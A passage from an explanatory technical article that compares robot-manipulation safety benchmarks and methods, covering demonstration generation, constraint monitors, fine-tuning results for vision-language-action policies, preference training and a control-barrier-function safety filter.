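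The training data cover four groups of tasks: grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on the table, and avoiding a hand that is holding something. In some tasks the hand moves back and forth or in a circle, but it doesn't react to the robot. A fifth group, which has no demonstrations, tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions.

To generate demonstrations, a person specifies a few gripper poses relative to the object, such as those before the grasp, at the grasp, before placing and at placing. This takes 1.8 minutes per task, compared with 7.4 for teleoperation, and the same poses work wherever the object stands. Software makes five variants of each pose and picks one at each stage, so four stages allow $5^4 = 625$ combinations. The motion planner cuRobo then fills in the path between the poses, subject to

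$$\mathcal{A}(x(t))\cap\mathcal{O}=\emptyset \quad\text{for all } t$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x(t))$ is the space that the robot and anything it holds occupy at time $t$, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the space that the obstacles occupy. The condition requires no minimum gap between the two.

The team generated 500 candidate trajectories for each of 40 tasks. People then checked whether each one completed its task and satisfied its constraints, and kept 19,664 of the 20,000. They rejected less than 2%, so the planner had already filtered out nearly all the invalid ones.

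### Testing on withheld objects and positions

Each group has three levels of difficulty. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight policies on the first two levels and left the third out of the training data. Their benchmark ends a rollout at the first violation and counts it as a failure, so the success rate counts only rollouts without a violation. The table gives results for two of the policies, with the two training levels averaged.

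| Task group | What is new at the withheld level | $\pi_{0.5}$, training levels | $\pi_{0.5}$, withheld level | OpenVLA-OFT, training levels | OpenVLA-OFT, withheld level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping by a suitable part | Object orientations | 69.0% | 35.3% | 64.7% | 1.3% |
| Working with a person | Wording of instructions | 86.7% | 83.3% | 74.0% | 68.7% |
| Avoiding clutter | Obstacle shapes | 60.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 40.0% |
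| Avoiding a hand and its object | Hand poses and held objects | 57.0% | 51.3% | 56.0% | 42.7% |

The performance of $\pi_{0.5}$ drops much less with new obstacle shapes than with new object orientations. This makes sense because a robot can stay well away from an unfamiliar vase without knowing its exact shape, but a grasp has to fit the object. The withheld clutter tasks are also easier in one respect, because their obstacles stand still while those at the level below move.

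The ranking of the models is less informative because $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ had very different training settings. $\pi_0$ scored only 0.7% on the withheld clutter tasks, but it processed an eighth as many samples in training as $\pi_{0.5}$. Both trained for 30,000 steps, with 32 samples per step for $\pi_0$ and 256 for $\pi_{0.5}$.

A separate comparison gives the best evidence that obstacles in the training data matter. In tests among obstacles, $\pi_{0.5}$ collided in 75.7% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 80.3% without any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles, the figures were 60.3% and 64.0%. After training on the full dataset, they were 10.0% and 11.7% on the withheld hand-avoidance tasks. The paper does not specify which tasks were used to test the models fine-tuned without obstacles, so these figures may not be directly comparable, but the gap is large.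 It shows that demonstrations of avoiding obstacles are valuable, but not that the constraint had to be written as a formula, since careful teleoperation around the same obstacles might have worked too.

$\pi_{0.5}$ also seems to have learned to respond to obstacles rather than simply copy detours. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from the clutter tasks, the arm moved directly to the target. They show an example path but do not report how often the arm did this.

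Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task reduced the collision rate on the withheld hand-avoidance tasks from 12.7% to 10.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 20.0% to 11.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. If these percentages come from 150 rollouts each, as in the main results, the difference for $\pi_{0.5}$ is about four collisions, which could be due to chance.

Most of the remaining failures were not collisions. With 500 demonstrations per task, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 51.3% of these rollouts, collided in 10.0%, and did neither in about 39%. Cui and colleagues report that failed policies often stopped, wavered until time ran out, bent the arm into an awkward position or picked up the wrong object, none of which a collision rate alone would measure.

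### Filtering demonstrations with the test's own monitor

ManiGuard (Peng and colleagues, August 2026) is a household benchmark with 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each of 200 tasks. Its constraints are formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf). The demonstration generator starts from 1,547 grasps that people marked on 221 objects. A template for each of the six kinds of task lists the movements in order, such as moving an obstacle, opening a drawer, placing the object and closing the drawer. cuRobo plans the free movements, and the simulator runs the result.

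The monitor that later scores the policies also checks every demonstration. The generator keeps a demonstration only if it completes the task without a violation, and stores the monitor's label for each rule at every time step. The training data and the test therefore use the same definition of safety.

But because the generator discards every violation, practically all the labels in the released data are "safe". They show which rules applied and when, but a model trained to predict them could score almost perfectly by predicting "safe" every time. Keeping the discarded trajectories in a separate folder would have made the labels far more useful for training a violation detector.

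Peng and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on each kind of task. These results are for $\pi_{0.5}$, the best of the four, in the original scenes. A rollout counts as engaged once the robot touches an object that matters to the task.

| Task | Constraint | Safe success | Engaged rollouts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an object out of clutter | Nothing falls, tips over or spills | 80% | 0% |
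| Put an object in a drawer | Nothing falls or tips over | 0% | 30% |
| Put a lid on a container and move it | The container stays on the table until the lid is on, and never falls | 10% | 3% |
| Take an object from a stack | Nothing falls or tips over | 20% | 30% |
| Close a jar and move it | The jar stays on the table until closed, and never falls or tips over | 27% | 39% |
| Wipe a container and pour food into it | The robot never touches or drops the food | 0% | 45% |

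### How much safer fine-tuning made the policies

For $\pi_{0.5}$, violations fell from 54 to 21% of engaged rollouts. Fine-tuning also made the models attempt far more tasks. The effect on the overall violation rate follows from

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged})\times P(\text{violation}\mid\text{engaged})$$

For $\pi_{0.5}$ after fine-tuning, this gives $0.837 \times 0.209 = 0.175$, or 17.5%. Each table entry shows the rate before and after fine-tuning. The last column is calculated from the published counts and leaves out the clutter tasks, where no policy violated a rule in simulation.

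| Policy | Engaged | Violations, all rollouts | Violations, engaged rollouts | Violations, engaged rollouts without clutter tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 41% → 84% | 22% → 18% | 54% → 21% | 61% → 29% |
| $\pi_0$ | 56% → 96% | 17% → 24% | 30% → 25% | 51% → 35% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 17% → 37% | 51% → 42% | 61% → 58% |

An owner who switched from the untuned SmolVLA to the fine-tuned one would see more than twice as many violations, because the robot would now attempt its tasks. The last column also shows that $\pi_0$ improved more than its headline figures suggest, since much of the untuned version's activity was on the clutter tasks. SmolVLA hardly improved outside those tasks.

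The absence of violations on clutter tasks in simulation did not hold on hardware. Peng and colleagues ran one clutter scene on a physical Franka arm, changing the target's appearance in half of the rollouts and the objects' positions in the other half. The operator judged 17 of $\pi_{0.5}$'s 30 rollouts unsafe, compared with none of 30 in the matching simulation. The operator may have been stricter than the simulated monitor, which accepts tilts of up to 45° for dry objects in these tasks. Across 12 such comparisons on clutter and drawer tasks, simulation was a good predictor of which policies would complete more tasks on the physical arm (a correlation of 0.91 between success rates) but a very poor predictor of how often they would violate a constraint (a correlation of 0.09 between violation rates).

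### From eight demonstrations to forty

To find out whether more data would close the remaining gap, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on different numbers of demonstrations for the clutter and drawer tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | Clutter, safe success | Drawer, safe success | Drawer, violations in engaged rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 14 of 19 |
| 8 | 64% | 1% | 36 of 103 |
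| 20 | 67% | 4% | 34 of 105 |
| 32 | 78% | 1% | 44 of 105 |
| 40 | 80% | 0% | 31 of 104 |

On clutter, where safety was never the difficulty, more demonstrations led to more completed tasks. On the drawer tasks, the first eight demonstrations roughly halved the violation rate, and the next 32 made no clear difference. The rise at 32 demonstrations could be chance, especially because the 105 rollouts are three attempts at each of 35 scenes.

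Every model trained for two passes through its data, so the model with 40 demonstrations per task also trained about five times as long as the model with eight. Some of the improvement on clutter may come from the longer training. The longer training also makes the result on the drawer tasks more discouraging, because neither extra data nor extra training helped.

Peng and colleagues conclude that safety may need different data, such as trajectories close to failure, recoveries and alternative safe approaches. The experiment supports the claim that the data they used is not enough, but only for one model and one kind of task. They didn't train on the data they recommend, so its benefit remains a hypothesis. The drawer tasks are also long, with a limit of almost five minutes per rollout, and the policy may simply have been unable to finish them.

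The lack of variety in the 40 demonstrations may be part of the explanation. They vary the grasp, approach and lift height, but each task keeps the same objects in the same layout. When the researchers moved the jar and everything around it to another part of the table, $\pi_{0.5}$'s safe success on the jar tasks fell from 27% to zero. *LIBERO-Safety* randomises its training layouts, and $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on its clutter tasks fell only from 58.0% to 56.3% in new layouts, although collisions rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

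The timing of violations also suggests what to record. SmolVLA's first violation typically came almost as soon as it touched something, even after fine-tuning. In the stack tasks, the fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ typically got about a quarter of the way through the time left after first contact before its first violation. SmolVLA probably needs more examples of careful approaches, and $\pi_{0.5}$ more examples of what to do once it is holding something.

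### Putting the constraint in the prompt

PASTEL received its constraint as text, and Peng and colleagues tried something similar. They fine-tuned three policies with the safety rule left out of the instruction, written in English or written as a formula, and used the same wording in the test. The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ were:

| Task and wording | Engaged rollouts without a violation | Safe success |
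|---|---|---|
| Jar, no rule | 61% | 27% |
| Jar, English | 74% | 24% |
| Jar, formula | 69% | 14% |
| Stack, no rule | 70% | 20% |
| Stack, English | 62% | 23% |
| Stack, formula | 63% | 27% |

Stating the rule made the robot safer but less successful on the jar tasks, and had the opposite effect on the stack tasks. Each row covers only about 80 rollouts, so some of these differences may be noise. The other two policies also became safer on the jar tasks when the rule was in English, but showed no consistent pattern on the stack tasks.

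There is good reason to expect little from this kind of training, because each policy trained on one kind of task in which every demonstration followed the same rule. The rule's text therefore barely helped the policy predict the next action, and behaviour cloning did little to make the policy connect the two. PASTEL's formulas did help with prediction, because its dataset contained three kinds of trajectory and the formula identified which one to produce.

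A stronger dataset would pair the same scene with different rules. In one demonstration, the rule would forbid passing over a laptop, and the arm would go around it. In another, the rule would allow passing over the laptop, and the arm would take the direct route. A policy would have to use the rule's text to reproduce both demonstrations.

### Training on violations

None of the demonstrations from these three projects gives a policy an example of a violation to learn from. In the earlier example of flawless demonstrations, behaviour cloning could not distinguish a path that hit the vase from one that left extra room around it. A single labelled collision would distinguish them if the training method could use it.

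Offline reinforcement learning can. It trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, good and bad, using a reward for each step. The collection DSRL, which *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2023, adds a cost for each unsafe step. Its simulated tasks range from simple robot control to driving. The usual aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that solves

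$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le\kappa$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost and $\kappa$ is the permitted total. The limit applies to the average. If each unsafe step costs 1 and $\kappa$ is 5, a policy that is safe in nine rollouts and unsafe for 50 steps in the tenth stays within the limit. That may be acceptable for a robot that brushes against a curtain, but not for one that presses on someone's hand.

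Peng and colleagues suggest that their monitor's labels could supply such costs. However, their monitor stays in its "violated" state after the first violation. If every step in that state had a cost of 1, a robot that tipped a cup early in a rollout would accumulate a far higher cost than one that tipped it at the end, and a second tipped cup would add nothing. Assigning a cost only to new violations, with a monitor that resets after recovery, would avoid both problems. The dataset would also need to store the monitor's state as an input, because under rules such as the hygiene rule the same image and action can have different costs.

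OopsieVerse, a 2026 benchmark by Balaji and colleagues, records damage instead of violations. According to Fan and colleagues, the benchmark's software converts contact forces, temperature changes and contact with liquid into damage, and gives each object a health score from 0 to 100. A task counts as safely completed only if every object stays above 95, so a light knock that takes 3 points off a vase is allowed. This measure is closer to what an owner cares about than a single force limit for both glass and steel. However, someone has to set the damage parameters for each object by hand, and the mechanical damage is only as accurate as the simulated forces. Users also have to add the damage software to the simulator, so the method cannot score trajectories from an unmodified simulator.

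Preference training uses violations more directly. Fan and colleagues used the safety labels from their benchmark to build 607 preference pairs and trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred trajectory $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$, the standard DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right]\right)$$

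where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the safer trajectory becomes more likely relative to the less safe one. A flow-matching policy such as $\pi_{0.5}$ doesn't directly output these probabilities, so in practice DPO needs a substitute for them.

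Training with a few hundred pairs raised the share of rollouts without a violation on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. This cut unsafe rollouts by nearly two fifths. The result is encouraging, but it covers one policy and one suite of ten tasks. Most unsafe successes in that suite came from pushing nearby objects, and the method might do less to prevent spills or excessive force.

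This result isn't comparable with ManiGuard's larger reduction, because the two projects used different rules and tasks, and Fan and colleagues started from a policy that could already do the tasks. A direct comparison would require training two copies of the same competent policy, one on safe demonstrations only and the other on safe and unsafe trajectories from the same scenes. The unsafe trajectories would ideally come from the policy's own rollouts, since these contain the mistakes it actually makes.

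### Enforcing constraints while the robot runs

Many engineers would object that a robot shouldn't have to learn a constraint from examples. If the distance to the vase is measurable, software can check every movement before the robot makes it and change any that would come too close. Engineers can then adjust the limit without retraining the model, and the limit applies even in situations that no demonstrator recorded.

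*LIBERO-Safety* contains evidence for this view. On the held-out hand-avoidance tasks, the cuRobo planner never collided and succeeded 87.0% of the time, while the policy trained on its demonstrations collided in 10.0% of rollouts and succeeded in 51.3%. The planner had the exact position of everything in the scene, whereas the policy had only images, so the gap reflects both the planner's better information and the safety lost through imitation.

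Cui and colleagues also tested a filter that runs alongside a VLA. It uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit. Here, the function is

$$h(z)=d(z)-d_{\text{safe}}$$

where $d(z)$ is the shortest distance between the robot and any obstacle when the system is in state $z$, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required clearance. The policy proposes a short sequence of actions $\hat u_0,\ldots,\hat u_{H-1}$, and the filter replaces it with the sequence $u_0,\ldots,u_{H-1}$ that minimises

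$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\lVert u_k-\hat u_k\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\lVert u_k-u_{k-1}\rVert^2+\rho\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\xi_k$$

subject to

$$h(z_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(z_k)-\xi_k,\qquad \xi_k\ge 0$$

The first sum keeps the new actions close to the policy's. The second keeps them smooth, to avoid the jitter that correcting each action separately can cause. The condition on $h$ allows the robot to use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its remaining clearance at each step. The slack $\xi_k$ allows violations of this condition, with a penalty weighted by $\rho$.

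Suppose the required clearance is 5 centimetres, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the gripper is 15 centimetres from a bottle. The policy proposes moving 3 centimetres straight towards the bottle at each step, which would hit it on the fifth step. With no slack, the filter keeps the gripper at least this far away:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance without the filter | 15 cm | 12 cm | 9 cm | 6 cm | 3 cm | 0 cm |
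| Smallest distance the filter allows | 15 cm | 13.0 cm | 11.4 cm | 10.1 cm | 9.1 cm | 8.3 cm |

The gripper slows as it approaches the bottle and never comes within 5 centimetres of it. The gripper may also never reach its target, because a filter that makes small corrections to a straight path can leave the arm hovering in front of the bottle.

In the physical test, $\pi_0$ had to put a blue bowl on a white plate with a fragile bottle in between. The robot knocked the bottle over without the filter, but with the filter it went around the bottle and completed the task. Cui and colleagues present this as a case study and report no success or collision rates, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

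The filter needs a prediction of how the robot will move in response to each command and, at every step, the distance between every part of the robot and every obstacle. If a camera places the bottle 2 centimetres too far away, a required clearance of 5 centimetres shrinks to 3. Someone also has to specify what counts as an obstacle, because the robot must avoid the bottle but touch the bowl. Once it holds the bowl, the bowl has to count as part of the robot. The slack also means that the clearance isn't guaranteed, but some slack is hard to avoid, since a person may move a hand towards the arm faster than the arm can retreat.

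Cui and colleagues cite two other run-time methods. SafeBimanual uses constrained optimisation to adjust the movements of two-armed robots without changing the underlying policy. Latent Safety Filters use images and other observations directly to estimate which states are safe. They don't need a measured distance to the bottle, but they have to learn what an unsafe state looks like, which again requires recorded violations.

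A distance filter also can't enforce many of the constraints in these datasets. It could keep the arm away from a jar, but it couldn't make the robot close the jar before lifting it. To enforce that rule, the software would need a signal for whether the jar is closed and would have to block the lift until it is.
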